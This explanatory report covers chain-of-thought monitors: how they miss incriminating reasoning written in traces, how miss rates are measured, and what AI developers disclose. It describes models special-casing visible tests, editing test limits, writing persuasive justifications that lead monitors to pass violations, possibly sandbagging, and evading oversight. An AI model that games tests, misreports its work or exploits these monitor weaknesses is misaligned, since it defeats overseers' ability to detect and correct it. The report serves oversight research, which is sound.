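# When Monitors Miss Incriminating Reasoning That Is Written in the Trace

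## How a monitor can miss reasoning that is in front of it

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text an AI model writes while it works towards an answer or an action. Many current systems, known as reasoning models, are trained to write long traces before they answer. When the system is an agent that edits files and runs programs, the trace can be hundreds of paragraphs long. Most of it is in ordinary language, so a monitor can read it for signs of misconduct. The monitor may be a person, but it is often another language model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers, describes an automated monitor that reads the trace together with other relevant information and flags suspicious interactions. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely.

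Such a monitor can fail because the trace does not contain the incriminating reasoning, or because the monitor passes a trace that states this reasoning in plain language. The second kind of failure is present-but-missed reasoning.

### From a trace to an alarm

A monitor usually receives the task, the reasoning trace and an instruction saying what to look for. Some monitors also see the model's actions, such as commands it ran and files it changed. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) ask AI developers to publish results for monitors that see only the actions, only the trace, and everything together, because the differences show how much the trace contributes. The instruction also matters. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) distinguish monitors that look for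 an outcome (does the code cheat?), a process (did the model take a particular step?) and an influence (why did the model give this answer?).

After reading the trace, the monitor outputs a suspicion score, for instance from 0 to 100. Whoever runs the monitor sets a threshold, and any score above it raises an alarm. A monitor that only answers yes or no fits the same description. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) models the monitor as assigning a probability to each possible verdict and picking the most likely one. With two verdicts, this amounts to a threshold of one half.

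For incriminating reasoning to set off an alarm, six things have to happen in order:

1. The model writes the reasoning down.
2. The text is legible.
3. The monitor notices the passage.
4. The monitor understands what the passage means for the task.
5. The monitor judges it bad.
6. The monitor raises an alarm, which takes a score above the threshold.

When a monitor misses incriminating reasoning that is in the trace, the first two steps have succeeded and one of the last four has failed. Davies and Bearman use a coarser chain, in which one step, "the monitor must catch harmful behavior", covers all four. They say this step depends on the monitor being capable, not colluding with the model it watches, and resisting biased reasoning in the trace. They also note that a model can do well on every measure of trace quality and still get past its monitor.

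### Reasoning that is absent or unreadable

Failures at the first step can be large. Bürger and colleagues gave language models a difficult medical diagnosis task and compared how often a model reached the correct diagnosis with and without a patient attribute in the prompt. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that the model could not have reached without a trace, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence, so even a very able reader could rarely have found it there.

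A trace can also be easy to read but omit most of the reasoning needed to reach the output. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score traces from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a human can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the output). Anwar and colleagues applied both scales to a model they had trained on short Python problems with a reward for passing tests. Its traces averaged 4.0 for legibility and 0.8 for coverage. Newer models may leave more reasoning unwritten. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's September 2026 statement that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete with no trace "is greatly expanded".

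At the second step, the reasoning is in the trace but the reader cannot understand it. The model may drift into private shorthand or switch languages partway through, as Emmons and colleagues occasionally saw DeepSeek-R1 do. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside excerpts from its agents' traces in one incident report, presumably because readers could not have followed the originals.

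In 2025 neither defect was common on hard benchmark questions. Emmons and colleagues tested five reasoning models and found average scores of at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage. High scores mean that the first two steps of the chain hold, but the other four remain untested. Emmons and colleagues expect that the scores might fall if a model buried an incriminating passage in harmless text, but only indirectly, because the rater found the text hard to follow or missed the reasoning.

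### One paragraph in two hundred

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a function that counts the working days between two dates, both included, and supplies two tests. The second test covers 23 December 2024 to 3 January 2025 and expects 7, because three English public holidays fall in that period. The assistant's code ignores holidays and returns 10. In paragraph 137 of a 200-paragraph trace, the assistant writes that it will return 7 whenever the function is given exactly these two dates. It reasons that the user wants this because they asked for passing tests. The other 199 paragraphs deal with leap years, time zones and date formats. Both tests now pass, but the function is still wrong for every other period that contains a weekday holiday.

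Programmers call this special-casing. *TestJack* (2026), a work on auditing benchmarks for coding agents, describes its typical form as a chain of conditions that match the exact inputs in the tests. It recommends changing the input slightly to check for this. If the period starts one day later, the correct answer is 6, but the assistant's function returns 9. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls the same behaviour "visible-test overfitting" and lists it among the ways coding agents exploit their rewards.

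Anwar and colleagues studied this situation in an experiment where an agent was rewarded for passing two unit tests it could see. A third, hidden test checked whether the code worked more generally. The monitor read the task and the trace, but not the finished code, and had to decide whether the solution was genuine.

A monitor can overlook the sentence about returning 7 in paragraph 137. Its score then reflects only the ordinary work in the rest of the trace.

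Another monitor reads the paragraph and misunderstands it. Good code contains many conditions for particular inputs, such as an end date that precedes the start date, and a line about late December could pass for holiday handling. To see the trick, the monitor has to connect the two dates with the test that came with the task. Such errors are easy to make with technical material. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace in which a model claimed that null characters inside a text string would make a program write past the end of its memory buffer. A jury of three language models unanimously accepted the analysis. It was wrong, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character, so the buffer is large enough. The jury was judging the quality of an analysis, and the model had done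 nothing improper, but a monitor that cannot follow the code would be just as unable to catch a deliberate trick.

The monitor may also understand the paragraph but excuse it, for example because the user asked for passing tests. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) planted misleading hints in exam questions. In one case they show, the model openly wrote that it was relying on the hint, and the monitor called this reasonable use of the information.

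The same thing has happened with a real incident. In a September 2026 assessment of security exercises in which its models broke into real systems, Anthropic replayed one incident to a monitor. The model had written throughout that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the trace and about 50% when it could not.

Finally, the monitor may think the paragraph doubtful, give the trace a score of 60, and raise no alarm because the threshold is 70.

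These failures look the same from the outside because the monitor raises no alarm in any of them. One way to tell them apart is to give the same monitor only the task and paragraph 137. If it now raises an alarm, the surrounding text was probably the problem. If it still classifies the special case as acceptable, a shorter trace would not have helped.

Anwar and colleagues offer a more formal division, into two parts. The information gap measures how far the monitor's expectation of what the model will do, given the trace, departs from what the model really does. The elicitation error measures how far the monitor's verdict on a given output departs from the correct verdict on that output. Both are averages of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Let ε be the same kind of average for the verdicts of an ideal monitor and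 those of the real one. Then

ε ≤ information gap + elicitation error,

and the real monitor's accuracy differs from the ideal monitor's by at most √(2ε). If ε is 0.02, for example, the loss is at most 20 percentage points. A monitor that overlooks or misreads paragraph 137 will expect general code, which is an information gap. One that foresees the special case and lets it through commits an elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect the elicitation error to dominate with current language models, which have little ability to hide messages in their traces, and they cite monitors that misleading rationalisations had distracted.

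### Misses, false alarms and separation

A miss is a bad trace that the monitor doesn't flag, and a false alarm is a harmless trace that it flags. If 20 of 1,000 traces are bad, the base rate is 2%. If a monitor flags 15 of the bad traces and 10 of the 980 harmless ones, its detection rate (also called sensitivity or recall) is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its miss rate is 25%, and its false-alarm rate is about 1%.

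Plain accuracy is a poor measure of such a monitor. The monitor gives the right verdict on 98.5% of the traces, but one that never flagged a trace would be right on 98%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless traces correctly passed. It is 0.87 for the working monitor and 0.5, the level of chance, for the one that never flags a trace. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) multiplies the two shares instead, which gives 0.74 for the working monitor and 0 for the other.

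A monitor's miss rate also depends on the denominator. For Qwen3-14B, Yang and colleagues report that answers that followed a planted hint and escaped the monitor made up 2.28% of all cases. Only about a fifth to a quarter of all answers followed a hint, so the miss rate among those answers is four to five times as high. In another 54.7% of all cases, the monitor flagged the model even though it had resisted the hint.

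All these rates change with the threshold. A lower threshold brings fewer misses but more false alarms, and the right setting depends on the consequences of an alarm. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where the developer can easily have the model try again.

Two other measures of the scores do not depend on the threshold. The AUC, short for area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad trace scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for a monitor that scores at random and 1 for a perfect one. The separation, written d′, is the difference between the average scores of bad and harmless text, in standard deviations.

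If the scores of harmless and bad traces follow normal distributions with the same spread, the separation between their averages determines the miss rate at any given false-alarm rate. Let d′ be the bad average and z the threshold, both measured in standard deviations above the harmless average. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, the false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(z). The monitor misses bad traces that score below z, so the miss rate is Φ(z − d′). Holding false alarms to 1% requires a z of 2.33, so with a separation of 3 the miss rate is Φ(−0.67), or 25%.

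| Separation d′ | AUC | Misses at 5% false alarms | Misses at 1% | Misses at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 74% | 91% | 98% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 36% | 63% | 86% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 9% | 25% | 54% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 1% | 5% | 18% |

A monitor with an AUC of 0.98 still misses a quarter of the bad traces at a 1% false alarm rate, and more than half at 0.1%. A company that monitors millions of traces may well need the stricter setting, because even a 0.1% rate produces a thousand false alarms per million traces. These figures assume that the monitor's scores follow normal curves, which is an idealisation. A language model that scores traces from 0 to 100 may keep returning the same few round numbers, in which case its error rates have to be found by counting errors rather than calculated from the curves.

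### An accurate trace can still mislead its reader

Researchers call a trace faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the output. Suppose paragraph 137 is faithful, meaning that the assistant wrote the special case for the reason it gave. A monitor that accepts this reason correctly identifies what the assistant did but wrongly judges it acceptable. Motivated reasoning, which is skewed towards a conclusion already favoured, can mislead a monitor in this way even when the trace records it exactly.

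Li and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness and monitorability as separate properties that need separate evidence. Faithfulness is a relation between the trace and the model's internal computation. They call a behaviour monitorable when a given class of monitors detects it more accurately than a simple baseline on cases held back for testing. Showing that a behaviour is monitorable does not prove that the trace is faithful. In another of their experiments, a monitor correctly identified in all 22 cases whether a false appeal to authority had changed the model's answer, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the result left open whether the traces were faithful.

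By this definition, monitorability depends on both the trace and its reader. In the security study with the null characters, Li and colleagues gave an independent human expert the same material the jury had seen. Agreement between the expert and the first human assessor was moderate (0.56 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), but the jury's agreement with the humans was only about 0.15. Emmons and colleagues say that a human and an advanced AI monitor place different requirements on a trace, and they chose the human reader to obtain a lower bound. The necessity argument, that a task too hard to do without written reasoning must leave evidence a monitor can read, therefore depends on an assumption about who is reading.

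*Monitorability as a Free Gift* takes the opposite view and uses "monitorability" to mean an intrinsic property of the monitored model, independent of what the monitor can do. This definition is useful for comparing several models, or one model at several stages of training, because such comparisons hold the monitor fixed. But the paper's scores still come from the hits and false alarms of particular monitors, chiefly Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A developer who replaces the monitor, or changes what it sees, has to measure the miss rate again.

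## How misses are established and counted

We can call an unflagged trace a miss only if we know that the model did something wrong and that the trace contained evidence of it. Without that evidence, even a perfect monitor could not have caught the wrongdoing by reading the trace. Most tests directly establish either the wrongdoing or the presence of evidence, and infer the other.

### Ways of knowing that a trace was bad

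An expert can read the trace and mark the incriminating passage. In the working-days example, an expert who marks paragraph 137 establishes both the misconduct and where the assistant wrote it down. This method works in any field that has experts, such as physics or programming, but a long trace can take hours to read and experts do not always agree.

Human reviewers also change their minds. In July 2026 Anthropic described three of its security incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that the real internet was a simulation. It withdrew that reading in September, after its researchers had rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes with altered evidence, and examined the models' internal activations. The researchers now judged that the models had reasoned with a bias and acted recklessly. A monitor that passed those traces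 would have matched the human label in July but counted as a miss in September.

Some disagreements are about what counts as a bad trace. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of a monitor on artificial traces. In some of these, the model considers a harmful action and then decides against it. The monitor sometimes did not flag such traces, although Anthropic would have liked it to catch the clearer ones. A developer that considered the same traces harmless would report a lower miss rate for the same monitor.

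Checking outcomes with a program takes far less work than having an expert read traces. In the working-days example, a test with a slightly shifted period proves that the function is wrong, but not that the assistant special-cased the visible test, because an honest mistake about holidays would also give a wrong answer. The test also doesn't show what the trace contains.

For a few questions, the tester knows in advance what the trace should contain, because there is only one practical route to the answer. One example asks how many steps it takes to get from 22 to 1 by halving each even number, and tripling each odd number and adding one. A model that correctly answers 15 has almost certainly gone through 11, 34, 17 and so on, and the monitor has to find those numbers. If the model finds a valid shortcut that the tester overlooked, the monitor's correct report that the numbers are missing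 is counted as a miss. These questions also can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate, because when the answer is wrong, nobody knows whether the model took another route or made a mistake on the expected one.

Testers can also produce the bad trace themselves by writing it by hand, asking a model to play a misaligned character, training a model to misbehave, or giving an agent a secret side task alongside its ordinary work. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes a prototype test of whether monitors catch agents doing such side tasks. Testers know the truth about a planted case because they arranged it. However, real misconduct may look different, and the planted evidence may not be what the monitor responds to. Anthropic ran a trace-reading monitor on conversations from SHADE-Arena, a collection of tasks with hidden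 side goals, and the monitor flagged 96% of them. After the researchers removed all direct discussion of the side goal from the traces, it flagged 97%. The monitor evidently could flag the conversations without the plainest statements, so its flags on the original traces do not show that it detected those statements.

A stronger model, or a person with more time, can reread the traces that a monitor passed. Each trace the second reader flags is a possible miss, usually with the relevant passage identified. This method undercounts misses when both readers wrongly judge a trace harmless, and overcounts them when the second reader flags a trace that is harmless. Shared errors are most likely when the two readers are related models. Anthropic staged situations in which a Claude model acting as monitor might deliberately overlook misconduct by another copy of itself, and saw no concerning behaviour.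 But the samples were small, the scenarios were probably not very realistic, and another Claude model did most of the grading.

Running the same monitor with and without the trace, as in the replayed security incident, shows whether the trace changed the monitor's verdicts. It doesn't show which flagged actions were bad, so someone still has to determine that by one of the other methods.

### What a hint can show

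Many experiments on monitors add a hint to an exam question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. The monitor's task is to detect whether the model used the hint. Researchers like this method because it turns any existing set of questions into a test of monitors.

Suppose the model chooses B in 30% of runs without the hint and in 60% of runs with it. Of 100 runs with the hint, 60 end in B. At most about 30 of these would have ended in B anyway, so at least 30 are due to the hint:

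(0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5.

The hint may have led the model away from B in some runs where it would otherwise have chosen B. In that case, more than 30 of the 60 answers, and in principle all of them, are due to the hint.

The calculation does not identify the individual runs. All 60 have the same prompt and answer. Some traces may cite the professor, but the experimenter cannot use this to sort the runs, because the experiment is meant to test whether such traces reveal the influence.

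Because nobody can tell which individual runs the hint changed, a suite of monitorability tests that OpenAI published in December 2025 scores the monitor on the whole group. Suppose 60 runs with the hint end in answer B, at least 30 of them because of the hint. The monitor gets full marks for detection on that question if it reports hint use in at least 30 runs, whichever ones it picks. In the worst case, it could flag 30 runs that would have ended in B anyway, pass the 30 that the hint changed, and still get a perfect score. A lower count does establish misses. If the monitor flags only 24 runs, it has missed at least 6 that the hint changed.

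Weak hints make the test too easy. If the hint raises the share of B answers from 30% to 31%, it may be responsible for as few as one in 31 of them, and a monitor that flags one in 31 gets full marks. The suite drops questions on which the hint has too little effect, but this can leave very few. When critics of the suite ran the hint test in 2026 on three open DeepSeek models of different sizes, between 16% and 24% of the questions remained on two sets of hard mathematics and science problems. On a third set, of 500 mathematics problems, 3% to 5% remained. The remaining questions differ for each model, so two models' scores on the test are based on different sets of questions.

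In hint experiments, a monitor may fail to report a hint that changed the answer either because it overlooked a sentence about the hint or because the trace contained no such sentence. The failure rate is therefore at best an upper limit on how often the monitor misses reasoning that is written in the trace. A tighter estimate requires someone to read the traces the monitor passed and check whether they mention the hint.

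### Impossible tasks that were possible

The same suite contains coding tasks that are supposed to be impossible without cheating. The model receives a programming problem and a set of tests, which also limit the code's length or running time. The testers set this limit by dividing the length or running time of a reference solution by some factor, usually between 5 and 15 for length. They assume that no honest program can meet the limit, so they treat any run that passes all the tests as having cheated, for example by editing the tests. If the monitor raises no alarm on such a run, that counts as a miss.

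The critics rebuilt these tasks from the published instructions and gave each one to DeepSeek-V4-Flash five times. The model passed all tests in 24 of 250 length-limited runs and 24 of 125 time-limited runs. One of the critics read every passing run and found that some solutions were legitimate. In one problem, the reference solution was 1,317 characters long, which gave a limit of 96 characters. The model solved the problem properly in 93 characters by leaving out a general selection routine that the human programmer had included but the problem did not require.

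Other runs were harder to classify. A stricter version of the tasks forbids changes to the tests and uses larger factors. In one problem, the reference solution was 456 characters long and the limit was 20. The model raised the limit to 2,000 in the test file and wrote a program that worked. Models sometimes defend such edits by arguing that such an absurd limit must be a typo and that the user just wanted concise code. The critics found some of these arguments fairly convincing, but leaned towards calling the edits cheating.

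In the stricter version, 10 of 250 length-limited runs and 14 of 125 time-limited runs passed all tests. All 14 time-limited passes were genuine solutions, but the suite labels them as cheating, so a monitor that correctly flagged none of them would receive a detection rate of zero.

The critics also tested how much the labels mattered, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the monitor, and found that better labels removed only some of the apparent misses. Their score combined the detection rate with the share of harmless traces correctly left unflagged. When they counted only runs without a good justification as cheating, instead of all passing runs, the score on the length-limited tasks rose by about 17 percentage points. On the ordinary time-limited tasks, the score was zero under every definition of cheating because the monitor flagged none of the passing runs.

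The general effect is easy to calculate. Let m be the true miss rate, f the false-alarm rate, and w the share of supposedly bad traces that are really harmless. Then

measured miss rate = (1 − w) × m + w × (1 − f).

If one in ten traces labeled bad is actually harmless, a monitor with a true miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1% appears to miss 14.4% of bad traces. More than two thirds of those apparent misses are harmless traces that the monitor correctly passed. Label errors account for a larger share of measured misses as monitors improve, so a developer who wants to show a miss rate below 1% needs labels with an error rate below 1%.

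A bad trace can also be mislabeled as harmless. If the monitor flags it, that counts as a false alarm, and if the monitor doesn't, that doesn't count as a miss.

### Misses that nobody sees

In a test, someone has decided which traces are bad. In deployment, nobody knows how many bad traces there are, and people usually read only the traces that raised an alarm.

Suppose a company monitors a million traces, 100 of which are bad. Its monitor has a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

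| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,074 | 989,926 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one in 134 of these 10,074 alarms is real. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its researchers reviewed about 50 trajectories (full records of an agent's work on a task) by hand each week. At that pace, they would need almost four years to review all the alarms.

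Companies therefore put further filters between the monitor and the human reviewers. One of Anthropic's filters discards 95% of the first monitor's alarms. In the example, this would leave about 500 traces, or ten weeks of reading, but the filter can also discard real cases. Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day of ordinary traffic, and four reached the end of the pipeline. If the filter kept 80% of the real cases in the example, 60 of the 100 bad traces would reach a person, compared with 75 without the filter. Five transcripts are too few to establish that 80% rate, since four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 28% and 99%.

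Two real incidents also failed to reach the reviewers in the same pipeline. In both, Claude Mythos Preview had inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first monitor flagged both incidents, so a count of its errors alone would treat them as successes. Anthropic thinks they didn't reach the reviewers because the later stage prioritised more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

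Reviewers who see only alarms can work out what share of them is real, but not the detection rate. In the example they find 75 bad traces, so the detection rate could be 75% if the company has 100 bad traces, or 7.5% if it has 1,000.

A drop in flags is just as ambiguous. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent Codex. Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may behave better, but OpenAI also reports in the system card that it is harder to monitor than Sol, so some of the difference could be misses.

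Without a systematic search, misses may be discovered late and by chance. Anthropic found its first three security incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations in which a model might have had internet access. The search left out some transcripts that should have been included. Staff noticed them in August 2026 while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them, dating from January.

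### Random audits and planted tests

Auditors can look for unseen misses by reading a random sample of the traces that raised no alarm. This can turn up kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to test for, but it is inefficient when bad traces are rare. In the example, 25 of the 989,926 passed traces are bad, so a random sample of 1,000 has a 2.5% chance of containing even one. The auditors would have to read about 112,000 traces for a 95% chance.

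A clean sample is weak evidence that a monitor misses little. If a sample of 1,000 passed traces contains nothing bad, up to 0.3% of all passed traces could still be bad, at the 95% confidence level. At that upper limit, the monitor in the example would have missed almost 3,000 bad traces and caught 75, a detection rate of about 2.5%.

Auditors can improve on this by reading more of the traces that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70 and 9,000 traces scored between 50 and 70. If the auditors read every tenth one and find two misses, they can estimate that the band contains about 20. This works well for misses that the monitor scored close to the threshold. It catches fewer of the misses where the monitor overlooked the incriminating passage or rated it as excusable, because those traces get low scores and auditors read the smallest share of low-scoring traces.

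Anthropic used partly random review to check the models that score behaviour in its training and its automated tests. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose at random, by searching for specific strings of text, or by other methods that ignore the models' scores. They did not see "many important false negatives". This is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders cannot calculate a miss rate without the number of transcripts and misses. Even with those numbers, the transcripts found by string search could not support a rate, because the searches favour transcripts that contain the chosen words.

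Planted tests avoid the problem of the low base rate. The company inserts known bad traces into the monitor's ordinary traffic and counts how many raise an alarm. If the true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the chance that the monitor catches all n planted cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest miss rate still compatible with catching them all, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

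| Planted cases, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even a perfect result on 100 planted cases allows a miss rate of about 3%.

The same arithmetic applies when a search finds known cases again. After discovering the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is compatible with missing about half of all such incidents. It is also weaker evidence of how well the search finds unknown incidents, because the researchers knew what the four looked like when they designed it.

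The formula assumes that the planted cases are independent, but a hundred rewordings of the same trick are closer to one case than to a hundred. Anthropic therefore counted strategies instead of transcripts when a METR staff member tried to get misconduct past Anthropic's monitors. The newer monitor held up against 7.5 out of 10 strategies but almost never flagged the most successful one. An average over planted cases can hide such a gap, and any limit the cases establish applies only to misconduct that resembles them.

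### What companies disclose

The April 2026 update is unusually detailed for a company document. Anthropic ran one monitor that read only the model's output, including its trace, and another that also read the prompt. The table gives some of the published rates. For the second monitor, it shows results from the newer version, which reasons before answering.

| Monitor | Material | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
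| Output only | Artificial traces from a model playing a misaligned character | 72% |
| Output only | Ordinary internal traffic | 1.2% |
| Prompt and output | Artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Prompt and output | Real internal transcripts chosen for recklessness or security risk | 5 of 7 |
| Prompt and output | Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

The newer monitor caught all the artificial transcripts but only five of the seven real ones. Its predecessor, which answered without reasoning first, caught 92% of the artificial transcripts and six of the real ones. Seven is a very small sample, but the results suggest that progress on artificial cases may not carry over to real ones. The figures for ordinary traffic approximate false-alarm rates if nearly all of that traffic is harmless, which is likely, though nobody has read it all.

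These rates apply only to traffic the monitor checks. In April the prompt-and-output monitor checked a 25% sample of the exchanges in which the most common kinds of agent took actions, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. Because most agent transcripts contain many actions, the sample still included at least part of the majority of them. Anthropic suggests treating the gaps as a fixed reduction in the detection rate, so a monitor that checks 80% of bad traces and detects 90% of those catches 72% overall.

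Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) again has an appendix on internal monitoring and its evaluation. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), roughly half of the text that agents handle passed through the prompt-and-output monitor at some point, and humans still reviewed about 50 trajectories a week. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended the monitoring to most other internal uses of frontier agents.

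Tests on real incidents are rarer. Besides the incident in which the trace persuaded the monitor, Anthropic replayed two other incidents through part of this monitoring system, and the monitor flagged both. It would probably have missed one of them if the model had not written about the harm it was causing.

Outside reviewers have so far had little evidence to examine. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August report for METR using only its internal version. Anthropic could veto publication or redact passages, though it made no redactions. Such a review can test a company's argument, but the reviewers had no transcripts in which to look for misses. They expect different terms in future.

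OpenAI reports that the monitor for its internal agents flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a fellowship report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, objects that employees may notice only the obvious cases. Suppose that 80 of 100 bad transcripts are blatant and 20 are subtle, and that the monitor and the employees both catch all the blatant ones but none of the subtle ones. The monitor would then flag every transcript the employees flagged and still miss a fifth of the bad ones.

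Some disclosures warn that the error rates themselves may be unreliable. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra as saying that the company would probably not catch the model if it secretly underperformed on purpose. A misaligned model could therefore make monitorability tests misleading. The trade outlet Forkast reports that a trace-only monitor's detection rate fell below 11% when testers told Astra to evade oversight. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 says the model is among the best the company has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, which Anthropic considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

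GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot judge the overall effectiveness of either company's monitoring of internal agents. It notes that Anthropic publishes how often monitors flag artificial attacks, but not how often those attacks get through the later filters to a human reviewer. The April test with five transcripts is a small exception. GovAI asks companies to report:

- the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment
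- the share of artificial attacks that reach human review
- the share of those attacks that the reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also calls for artificial attacks that resemble real ones, since the rates mean little otherwise. Multiplying the first three figures gives the share of attacks that lead to a response. If a company monitors 80% of its traffic, sends 75% of the attacks in that traffic to reviewers, and the reviewers escalate 90% of those, then 54% of attacks lead to a response, provided attacks are no more common in the unmonitored traffic.

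Davies and Bearman, in their November 2026 version, focus on the monitor rather than on coverage. They request five disclosures, including the proportion of harmful behaviours that evade the monitoring system in standard scenarios, and want a shared set of threats so that outsiders can compare companies. They also say that when developers compare monitors with and without the trace, at least one scenario should contain biased reasoning. They rate Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's current reporting on detection as partial, and found no standard test or set-up that would make the figures comparable. They recommend repeating the audit with evaluators who work inside the companies, or with an independent verification body.

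They also ask developers to say how the monitor they tested differs from the one in use. This matters because, as Anthropic acknowledged in the April update, it regularly changed the filters behind its monitors without measuring how many real cases the new versions missed.

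## Justifications in the trace that persuade a monitor

In the security incident that Anthropic replayed, the monitor accepted the model's false claim that its environment was simulated. To learn what leads a model to write such justifications, and how often they persuade a monitor, researchers need more than one incident: a model that breaks a known rule many times and explains itself each time.

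### A model trained against its later instructions

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, towards one behaviour and then told it to do the opposite. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. For each training question the model wrote 16 answers. The later instruction was a short list of written principles, which they call a constitution. There were five settings:

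| Setting | Behaviour rewarded in training | What the constitution asks for |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Complying with harmful requests | Avoiding harmful content |
| Risky | Recommending the safer option | The highest possible payoff |
| Safe | Recommending the riskier option | The safer option |
| Now | Recommending the delayed benefit | The immediate benefit |
| Later | Recommending the immediate benefit | The greatest lasting benefit |

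HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, such as one for an email that talks someone into revealing their social security number. A second copy of Llama 3 8B rated each HarmBench answer from 1 to 10 for how fully it complied. In the other four settings, the model advised a user choosing between two options, and a program scored the recommendation as 0 or 1.

Howe and Carroll then put the constitution in the prompt and tested the model on 58 to 62 questions per setting. In one question, a samurai can have a well-made katana today or a legendary sword in a year. The constitution required the option with the greatest lasting benefit, but the model recommended the katana. It reasoned that the principle of helpfulness favours immediate benefits, although that principle only requires accurate, relevant and comprehensive information. It also restated the principle about lasting benefits but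 dismissed it because the samurai might not need the sword in a year. The monitor called this reasoning "a reasonable interpretation" and did not flag it.

Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning. To measure it, they had a language model grade each trace from 1 (fully genuine reasoning) to 5 (not at all genuine). Lying, jumps in logic and disregard for the constitution counted as warning signs. Motivated reasoning appeared in all five settings and became more common during training.

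A human also graded 50 traces. The two grades matched exactly in 27 cases and differed by at most one point in 46. Howe and Carroll report a kappa of 0.802. This must be a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, because unweighted kappa can't exceed the share of exact matches, here 54%. This agreement is good enough to show a trend across a test set, but the grade of any one trace could easily be off by a point.

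In the risky setting, the prompt also instructed the model to say which option it preferred and work out how each principle supported that choice. If the choice seemed to conflict with the principles, the model was to "explain how your choice actually fulfills them". This comes close to instructing the model to use motivated reasoning. The prompt stayed the same during training, so it doesn't explain why such reasoning increased, but it may explain why the model argued with the constitution instead of ignoring it.

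Other models under a similar conflict wrote no defence of their violations. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three larger open models with rewards that contradicted the stated task. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded outputs that exceeded it. The models learned to write outputs up to three times too long, while their traces mostly still discussed staying within the limit. Across three tasks, a monitor that read the task and the trace, but not the output, flagged on average 18% of the violations. Most of these misses belong to the first step of the chain, because the model never wrote down what it was going to do, so a monitor that was better at judging arguments would have helped little.

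### Judging the same answer twice

To test whether the justifications changed the monitor's verdict, Howe and Carroll had it judge each answer twice, once without the trace and once with it. They counted the violations that the monitor flagged without the trace but passed with it. For a small monitor, this number rose during training. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a stronger model, it stayed between 0 and 2 in each test set of about 60.

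Because the answer stays the same in this paired test, a monitor that flags it alone but passes it with the trace probably didn't fail to understand the violation. The trace most likely changed its verdict. *Persuasion Attacks Can Decrease Effectiveness of CoT Monitoring* shows that deliberate persuasion also lowers detection, but Howe and Carroll's model was not instructed to persuade anyone.

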